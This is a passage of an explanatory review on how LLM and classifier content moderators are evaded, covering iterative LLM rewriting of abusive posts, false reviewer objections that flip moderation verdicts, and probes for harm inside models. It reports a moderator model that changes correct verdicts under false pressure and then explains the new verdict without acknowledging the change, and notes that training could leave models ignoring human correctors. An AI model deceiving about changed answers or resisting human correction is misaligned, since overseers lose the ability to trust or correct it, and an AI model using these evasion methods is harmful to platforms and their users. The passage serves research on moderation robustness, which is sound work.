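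Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, possibly because an insult has to remain recognisable, whereas an advertiser needs only a few interested readers to work out a hidden contact detail. Jian and colleagues do not give a separate miss rate for the original abusive posts, so it is unclear how much of the 62.5 per cent miss rate is due to rewriting.

The contrast with SinoGlyphBench resembles an earlier result for Perspective, which handled most randomly chosen respellings but failed on most of those chosen by an attack program. The two Chinese benchmarks use different texts and rules, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the rise was 6 points with fixed alterations and 42 with repeated rewriting, which suggests that being able to try again matters a great deal.

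### Why 80 per cent is not a general failure rate

The models missed 38.4 per cent of the posts as found, but those posts had already escaped one moderation system. A random sample of harmful posts would include many that nobody had tried to disguise, and the models would probably miss fewer of them.

Jian and colleagues also instructed every moderator, in all five categories, to pass a post when the evidence against it was insufficient. They point out that the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so leniency alone cannot explain the increase in misses. But rewriting makes the evidence less clear, and the moderators were told to pass unclear posts, so some of the additional misses may be correct applications of a cautious rule. A stricter rule would probably catch more of the posts, but the benchmark contains no harmless ones, so it cannot show how many false alarms that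 rule would cause.

The success count also depends on a model's rating of whether the meaning survived. This model saw the original, which makes a disguise easier to decode, and the pass mark of 3 was fairly generous. For advertising, a text could pass even if a reader needed considerable reasoning to recover the contact details.

People checked 438 of the rewritten posts that had passed moderation and judged 81.3 per cent of them still harmful. About half of the original sample came from posts that the comparison model had rated too low to count. People judged 77.1 per cent of these low-rated posts harmful, compared with 83.8 per cent of the posts above the cutoff, so the rating did little to separate posts that had kept their meaning from posts that had lost it.

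Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound because it leaves out many posts that people still found harmful, but it also includes some that people found harmless. If 83.8 per cent of the counted successes were genuine, the leading models' average falls from 80.3 to about 67 per cent. Adding the genuine successes that the rating missed could raise it to at most about 83 per cent. Both figures are far above 38.4 per cent. However, the annotators presumably also knew the original intent.

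The choice of rewriting model affected the result even more. Gemini missed 73.0 per cent of the versions written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the rewriter in the main test. With Qwen3-32B as the rewriter, Gemini missed 39.9 per cent, barely more than the 37.1 per cent it missed without rewriting. For abuse, the figure fell from 48.3 to 24.0 per cent. Qwen3-32B apparently also rated whether the meaning had survived, so stricter ratings may account for part of the drop. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the figure was only 12.3 per cent, mainly because GPT-5.5 refused most requests or wrote harmless versions. The 80.3 per cent average therefore measures how a moderator performs against one capable rewriter that complies with requests.

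That rewriter also received the moderator's reasons as well as its verdicts, which is more help than a commenter would normally get. To see how much depended on this feedback, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 posts rewritten against one leading model and gave them to another. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini missed 32 to 37 per cent of the posts before rewriting, 72 to 77 per cent of those rewritten against themselves, and 49 to 55 per cent of those rewritten against one of the others. A little under half of the increase therefore carried over to a moderator that had given no feedback. This part probably reflects weaknesses that the models share, and the rest depends on the model under attack.

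### Fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data

Jian and colleagues also tried to improve the three small models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a specific task. They used 5,000 real, expert-labelled posts from a moderation platform. The posts covered the same five categories as the benchmark, and half were harmful. The table shows the percentage of rewritten posts that each model missed.

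| Model | All posts, before | All posts, after | Abuse, before | Abuse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 89.1 | 98.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6 | 92.5 | 96.8 | 97.0 |

Fine-tuning made one model slightly better, left another almost unchanged and made the third slightly worse. Repeated runs on a small part of the benchmark usually differed by less than a point, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the changes of two or three points. But miss rates were already above 90 per cent, so the benchmark could hardly show a model getting worse.

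The rewriting program also started afresh against each fine-tuned model, so a model that had learned to recognise some disguises would face different ones. This is a harder test than most of those in the last section, where the altered texts often resembled the training examples. But the training posts were ordinary moderation data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the rewritten posts and then ran the program against it again.

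### When a reviewer disputes the verdict

Some platforms have a language model judge a post first, then let a human reviewer agree or object before the model gives its final verdict. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested what happens when the objection is false. A model first labelled a text as hateful or normal. The researchers then showed it the same text again, with its earlier verdict and a message attributing the incorrect label to a trained human annotator.

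Some messages contained only this disagreement. Others added a plausible but misleading reason, a looser or stricter rule for what counts as hateful, or both. The table shows accuracy on a collection of social media posts about stereotypes and social bias. Hateful and normal texts had equal weight, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Model | No objection | Disagreement only | With false reason and new rule |
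|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3 | 74.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 52.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 24.2 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.1, Gemini and Claude were about equally accurate before the objection, but their accuracy differed widely afterwards, so a model's initial accuracy did not predict how firmly it would keep to a correct verdict. Larger models were not always firmer either. Among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the objection and the least accurate after the strongest version of the objection.

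Most of the models gave in more easily when the reviewer called a normal text hateful than when the reviewer defended a hateful one. On a second dataset, the strongest objection lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 77 to 45 per cent on normal texts and from 76 to 61 per cent on hateful ones. Llama did the opposite, and on the first dataset it recognised 75 per cent of hateful texts before the objection and less than 1 per cent after it. Someone could use false objections to get harmless posts removed as well as to protect hateful ones.

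This is a different kind of failure from missing an altered insult. The text stays the same, so the model has no unfamiliar spelling to decode and nobody needs to check whether the meaning survived. But the model now also has the opinion of a supposed expert as evidence. The attacker is different too, because an ordinary commenter can alter a comment but cannot normally write to the model as a reviewer.

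Changing a verdict after an objection can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 84 per cent of the time, a reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right in 0.84 × 0.10 = 8.4 per cent of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.16 × 0.90 = 14.4 per cent. When they disagree, the reviewer is right about 63 per cent of the time, so a model that defers will make fewer mistakes. The reviewers in this experiment were always wrong, but the models had no way to detect this. A human moderator who understands what abuse is might also defer to a more experienced colleague.

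However, the models deferred far more than the quality of the objections justified. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B correct objections with a reason and a rule, its accuracy rose from 76 to 97 per cent. With false objections of the same form, it fell to 22 per cent. The model mostly adopted the reviewer's answer whether or not it fitted the text. The researchers also asked it to explain its final verdicts after an objection that supplied a new rule. On the second dataset, about a third of its explanations cited evidence in the text for the reviewer's label without mentioning that the model had changed its answer, and only 8 per cent acknowledged the change.

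Telling Qwen3-8B to set aside the reviewer's opinion and judge only the text raised its accuracy from 22 to 44 per cent, still far below the original 76. The same instruction raised Gemma's accuracy by only 2 points. Adding a second reviewer who defended the correct label brought Qwen3-8B to 54 per cent, but nearly all the improvement came on hateful texts, and the model still labelled most normal texts as hateful.

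Fine-tuning worked much better here than against rewritten posts. Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of disputed verdicts. Qwen3-8B then scored 88 per cent without an objection and 85 per cent after the strongest false one. Unlike the rewriting program, the false reviewer did not adapt to the trained model, and the objections in the test had the same form as before. The researchers do not report whether the trained models still accepted correct objections. A model that had learned to ignore every reviewer would do just as well on this test. Human reviewers could then no longer correct its mistakes.

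## Does a wrong score show a different concept of harm or a failure to read?

A classifier may give "You are an idiiot" a low score because it didn't recognise the misspelled word, or because it recognised the insult but didn't score it as toxic. The score alone doesn't show the cause, and only some possible causes would support the conclusion that the classifier's concept of harm differs from people's.

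### Four explanations of a missed insult

Each explanation in the table predicts what would correct the error and what else the classifier would do.

| Explanation | What should correct the miss | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier did not recognise the word | Restoring the standard spelling | The same alterations disrupt classifiers for unrelated tasks |
| It relied on a shortcut feature, such as a particular insulting word | Putting the cue back | It flags harmless comments that contain the cue and misses correctly spelt insults that lack it |
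| It learned to answer the raters' question, which differs from whether a comment is harmful | New ratings and retraining | New people who answer the raters' question agree with the classifier |
| It recognised the insult, but its threshold or rule let the comment pass | A lower threshold or a stricter rule | The insult still scores higher than harmless comments, or the model can explain why it is insulting |

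More than one explanation can be true of the same classifier. The toy model misses "idiiot" but catches it once the spelling is corrected. It also relies on a shortcut, because it gives a high score to "He called me an idiot". If correcting the spelling restores the score, then the misspelling caused the miss, but the classifier may still be scoring the plain text for the wrong reason.

The question raters were asked is unlikely to explain why a classifier misses misspelt toxic comments. Annotators in the study by Gil and colleagues called misspelt comments toxic almost as often as unaltered ones, so a classifier that reproduced such answers would flag both. The question is a more plausible cause when a classifier misses polite hostility, because a rater asked whether a comment is rude may find nothing rude in it.

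### Restoring the spelling

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested the failure-to-read explanation directly in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and generated 2,000 altered versions of each, 1,000 at a moderate rate of alteration and 1,000 at a rate that changed nearly every letter of the toxic words. Their program replaced letters with similar-looking characters, inserted punctuation or spaces, and repeated letters. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the moderate rate and 22 at the high rate.

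They then passed the altered comments through a filter that searched for disguised words and restored their spelling. At the moderate rate, the average score returned to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments, and the largest gap was 0.15. At the high rate, 20 comments came within 0.03, and the largest gap was 0.26. Perspective did not change, so whatever it had already learned about these insults was enough to flag them once they were spelled in the usual way.

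However, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano gave the filter a list of 23 toxic words and phrases from the same comments, so it never had to infer which word a writer meant. They also did not test it on harmless comments with altered spelling, so the experiment could not measure how often the filter would change a harmless comment to include an insult.

A second part of the experiment suggests that Perspective relied on a shortcut, giving high scores to insulting words even when they were negated. It scored "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" at 86 per cent. Deleting "NOT idiots" lowered the score to 25 per cent, and replacing those words with "clever" lowered it to 24 per cent. Perspective could read every word of the negated sentence, so a spelling corrector would not have helped. Its scores for negated comments fell between February and September 2017, but most remained above 50 per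 cent.

### The same alterations on other tasks

If altered spelling prevents a classifier from recognising words, it should cause errors whatever the classifier is meant to detect. Le and colleagues also tested ANTHRO, their collection of spellings from real comments, on two Google services unrelated to abuse. It changed the result 80 per cent of the time for the service that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and 93 per cent of the time for the one that sorts texts by topic (the paper's main text gives 90). Adding TextBugger's typos raised the rates to 86 and 100 per cent.

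These rates are close to ANTHRO's averages of 75 and 85 per cent against the two types of abuse classifier. The comparison is rough, because the models and texts differed and a topic service has many wrong topics to choose from. But a general weakness with unfamiliar spelling would explain all of these results, without any special difficulty with harm.

The result doesn't rule out shortcuts, since a sentiment classifier may also depend on a few telling words. ANTHRO's collection includes respellings of ordinary words such as "hilarious", and a service that relies on that word to recognise a good review will fail when it doesn't recognise the respelling. But because attacks succeed at similar rates against sentiment and topic classifiers, a high success rate alone isn't evidence of what a toxicity classifier has learned about harm.

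### Write it out, then judge

A better test would measure reading and judgement separately on the same comments. As an invented example, suppose that people find 200 altered comments insulting and an LLM moderator misses 60 of them. The experimenter then asks the model to rewrite each comment in standard spelling, and it fails on 45 of the 60. The model couldn't judge insults it couldn't read, so only the other 15 can be evidence about its concept of harm.

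The experimenter should also ask the model to write out the 140 comments it caught. If it fails on 14 (10 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of the misses, then failure to read is a good explanation for most of the misses. If it fails on 105, the rate is also 75 per cent, and the model is no more likely to catch a comment it can read than one it can't. It may then be reacting to the odd spelling itself, which the experimenter could test with harmless comments altered in the same way.

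The 15 comments that the model could read but still missed need further sorting:

1. The experimenter gives the model the plain versions. It blocks 8 and passes 7.
2. Of the 8 it blocks, 5 had scored about 0.83 in plain spelling and 0.78 when altered, on either side of a threshold of 0.8. A slightly lower threshold would have caught both versions.
3. The other 3 had scored far lower when altered. When the experimenter tells the model to write out each comment before judging it, the model blocks all 3. It was able to read these comments but apparently did not use that ability when it had to give a verdict at once.
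4. The 7 it passes in plain spelling were not missed because of the alteration. The site's written rule allows insults to politicians, and 4 of the 7 are of that kind.

This leaves 3 of the original 60 comments that might show a different concept of harm. If they are like "You have the wit of a doorstop", which contains no insulting word, the model probably relies on insulting words. The experimenter would also have to check that the raters' question covers such comments. Three comments are too few to estimate how often this happens, so a real test would need to start with thousands.

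Asking a model to write a comment out in standard spelling is an imperfect test of whether it can read the comment. A model may refuse to repeat an insult that it has understood, and the request itself is a hint that something in the comment is disguised. Perspective produces only scores, so the test doesn't work on it. A correctly spelt paraphrase has no spelling to restore, so the experimenter would instead ask what the comment implies about its target.

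*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, the closest existing study, tested both restoration and classification. Three native speakers restored 500 altered sentences with an average score of 82 on chrF, which measures how closely two texts' character sequences match on a scale from 0 to 100. A Qwen2.5 model trained on such alterations scored 36, and GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples. The models therefore often failed to reconstruct sentences that people could still read.

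In the same study, a multilingual classifier trained on plain Korean comments had an F1 of 95 on plain text and 54 on altered text. After training on altered comments, it scored 96 and 90. It already classified plain insults well and needed training on the altered spellings, which fits the explanation that it had failed to read them. But the study tested restoration only on neutral sentences, so it cannot show whether a model misread the insults it missed.

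In a third task, language models had to turn altered toxic sentences into plain, polite ones. The researchers found that when the models had five examples to follow, they often restored the words but left the abuse in. In these cases the models had read the altered words correctly. Leaving the abuse in does not necessarily mean they misjudged what is abusive, because a model can recognise an insult and still be bad at rewriting it politely.

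### Performance and competence

Psychologists face a similar problem when they study minds that cannot explain themselves. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone argues that poor control of their hands hides what they know.

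Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking even if it could learn a language, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Firestone concludes that this makes it safer to say chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

He proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose a task that suits each. The second applies to misspellings. A word-based classifier receives "You are an idiiot" as "You are an" followed by an unknown token. A person who saw "You are an ____" might suspect an insult but could not be sure, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked the concept.

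Firestone accepts that some failures persist even when the test is fair. He describes an experiment in which image classifiers performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. The nearest equivalent in moderation is negation. HateCheck's harmless negated sentences are short, correctly spelt and complete, but Perspective still flagged nearly all of them in 2020. Missing input and unfamiliar spelling cannot explain these errors, so they are better evidence of a difference in competence than any failure on misspelt words.

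A critic can reply that the distinction excuses machines too easily, because someone can always blame a failure on an obstacle and assume the machine understands. The toy model has only a weight of 4 for "idiot" behind the obstacle. Firestone's best answer is that the distinction doesn't assume hidden competence, because it requires a second test without the obstacle. The machine may fail that too, as Nim did. The toy model passes when the insult is spelt correctly but fails when somebody merely reports it.

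Classifiers also need to be compared with how people actually perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. People also misread altered words, and they disagree about which unaltered comments are abusive. If a third of readers find a comment harmless, a classifier that doesn't flag it has not failed to match a concept of harm that all readers share.

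### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the strongest case that adversarial examples reveal a real difference between what machines and people learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argue that classifiers learn patterns that really predict the label but that people do not use, and that an attacker succeeds by changing those patterns.

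They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. The labels made no sense to a person, so the new classifier must have learned mostly from the slight changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

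In a harder version, pictures from the same class always got the same wrong label, so the visible shapes pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 43.7 per cent of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues define such features mathematically. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for an input x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input.

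The definition also works for text. Suppose half of all comments are toxic (y = +1), and the exact string "idiot" appears in 30 per cent of toxic comments and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Let f be 1 when the string is present and 0 when it isn't.

- Before any attack, the average is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.14, so the string is useful.
- If attackers may misspell words, the string disappears from every toxic comment. The average becomes 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, so the string is not robust.

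A feature that was 1 for every spelling readers recognise as "idiot" would keep its average of 0.14. Training on correctly spelt comments does not favour this feature over one that is 1 only for the correct spelling, because the two have the same values on all the training data.

The account by Ilyas and colleagues supports the view that a fooled classifier has learned something other than the human concept. In their account, the classifier makes no mistake by the standard of its training, which rewarded any feature that predicts the label. People decide that a misspelling should make no difference, which is why the researchers call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon".

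One reply is that some adversarial examples are ordinary faults. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. An altered text that fools several classifiers is more likely to exploit predictive features, because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones but need not share blind spots. In HateBench, about half of the texts altered to fool a copy of Perspective also fooled Perspective itself, so both kinds were probably present.

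Another reply is that the features may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile patterns in images are entangled with meaningful ones. This is easier to see in text, where the string "idiot" is fragile but readers recognize it as an insult.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner also asks whether people would use these features to categorise things if they could recognise them. They might sometimes do so for photographs, but for abuse they often would not. A moderator who learned that neutral words for certain groups predict the label "hate speech" in HateXplain would still have no grounds for removing a harmless sentence about one of those groups. A classifier that uses the group's name as evidence therefore differs from people in an important way, even if its predictions are usually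 right.

### Does a concept have to cover every spelling?

The argument from evasion assumes that anyone who has the human concept of abuse also ignores the same changes to a text that humans ignore when judging whether it is abusive. If that means recognising an insult in every spelling, nobody has the concept. People who easily read "probelm" may be unable to read "fyoblem". Someone who reads only Korean, or who cannot read at all, may understand perfectly well what an insult is and still be unable to tell that the written sentence "You are an idiot" is one.

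The assumption should therefore be that people who have the concept of harm give two texts the same verdict when they can tell that the texts mean the same thing. A classifier that cannot recognize "idiiot" as "idiot" is then no longer a counterexample, and its low score is not evidence about its concept of harm.

The best reply is that a person who cannot read can still hear an insult, see someone's reaction to it, or explain why it was hurtful, whereas a text classifier has only strings of characters. If the classifier responds only to a fixed set of strings, and not to anything they have in common, it is hard to say what its concept would consist of apart from the list. On this view, a concept need not cover every spelling, but it must extend to some cases the learner has never seen.

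That requirement is reasonable, but new spellings are a poor way to test it. A classifier could pass by learning to correct spelling and still have only a list of words. A better test uses both new insults in ordinary spelling and harmless sentences that contain familiar insults. A classifier that gets both right has learned more than a list of words, even if it still misses "idiiot".

### Looking for harm inside the model

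Researchers can also look inside a language model for signs that it has detected harm in a text, regardless of its answer. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the numbers the model computes while processing the text. If the probe still detects harm after someone rewords the text, that is some evidence that the model represents more than the wording.

Impressive early results often depended on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in seven language models. The probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time on requests from the same collections as their training data, but they recognised at most 43 per cent of harmful requests from new collections, and sometimes almost none. A method that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the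 probes on the familiar data.

The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had learned typical phrasing, so they correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the innocent requests, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had also learned trigger words, and they flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

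These results are about the probes, and the language models may still represent harm in some other way. A probe finds whatever best separates its two sets of examples, so if harmful and harmless requests are phrased differently, it can separate them by phrasing alone. The same problem arises with honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an internal signal for honesty separated honest from dishonest cases almost perfectly on the original questions. On paraphrased questions, it ranked a random pair correctly only 52 to 59 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

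Typos can also make a probe miss malicious text that the model itself has probably understood. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious messages, with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. An average of about three small typing errors per message, most of them near the end, cut the detection rate from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. In a separate check, a language model judged that the errors left a message's intention unchanged in 94.6 per cent of cases.

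The probe read the model's internal numbers only at the last token of the message. A typo changed those numbers sharply at the word where it occurred, but most of the effect had faded about ten tokens later. The researchers therefore added a short fixed text after each message and read the numbers there, which reduced the loss in detection from 12 points to 0.6. The model still had the information, but the last token of the message was a bad place to read it. This resembles Firestone's example of the babies, where a different measurement uncovered knowledge that the first had missed.

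The typos in that experiment were ordinary slips, and most were not aimed at the words that made a message malicious. David and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues (2026), who altered the harmful keywords in requests to four open models. Their probes' accuracy fell from about 95 to about 80 per cent. Altering a keyword may impair the model's understanding of the request as well as the probe's ability to detect that understanding, so the drop is harder to attribute to the probe alone.

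There is less evidence about insults than about harmful requests. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that a language model trained on some toxic text separated toxic from harmless text more clearly in its internal representations than one trained without it. A clearer separation on ordinary text might still fail on altered text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained its toxicity probes on labels from an existing RoBERTa toxicity classifier. Such a probe can inherit the classifier's blind spots and reflect the question the classifier's raters were asked, so its agreement with the classifier is weak evidence that the language model has a concept of harm.

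*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bears on the fourth explanation, that a model recognises harm and lets it pass. It reports separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal made them refuse without changing their judgement of the request. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the signals and observed the effect. They also conclude that the harmfulness signal is more reliable than the decision to refuse when the form of a request varies.

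Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar division between moral judgement and refusal. In the model he tested most thoroughly, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and drew little on the broader moral information that the model used to judge right and wrong. The pattern varied between models, and in Llama refusal drew on much more of that information.

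A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, so its final answer does not fully show what it has recognised. But both studies concern requests to a chatbot. An LLM moderator judges comments addressed to somebody else, and its decision to block or pass them may not depend on the same signals as a chatbot's refusal.
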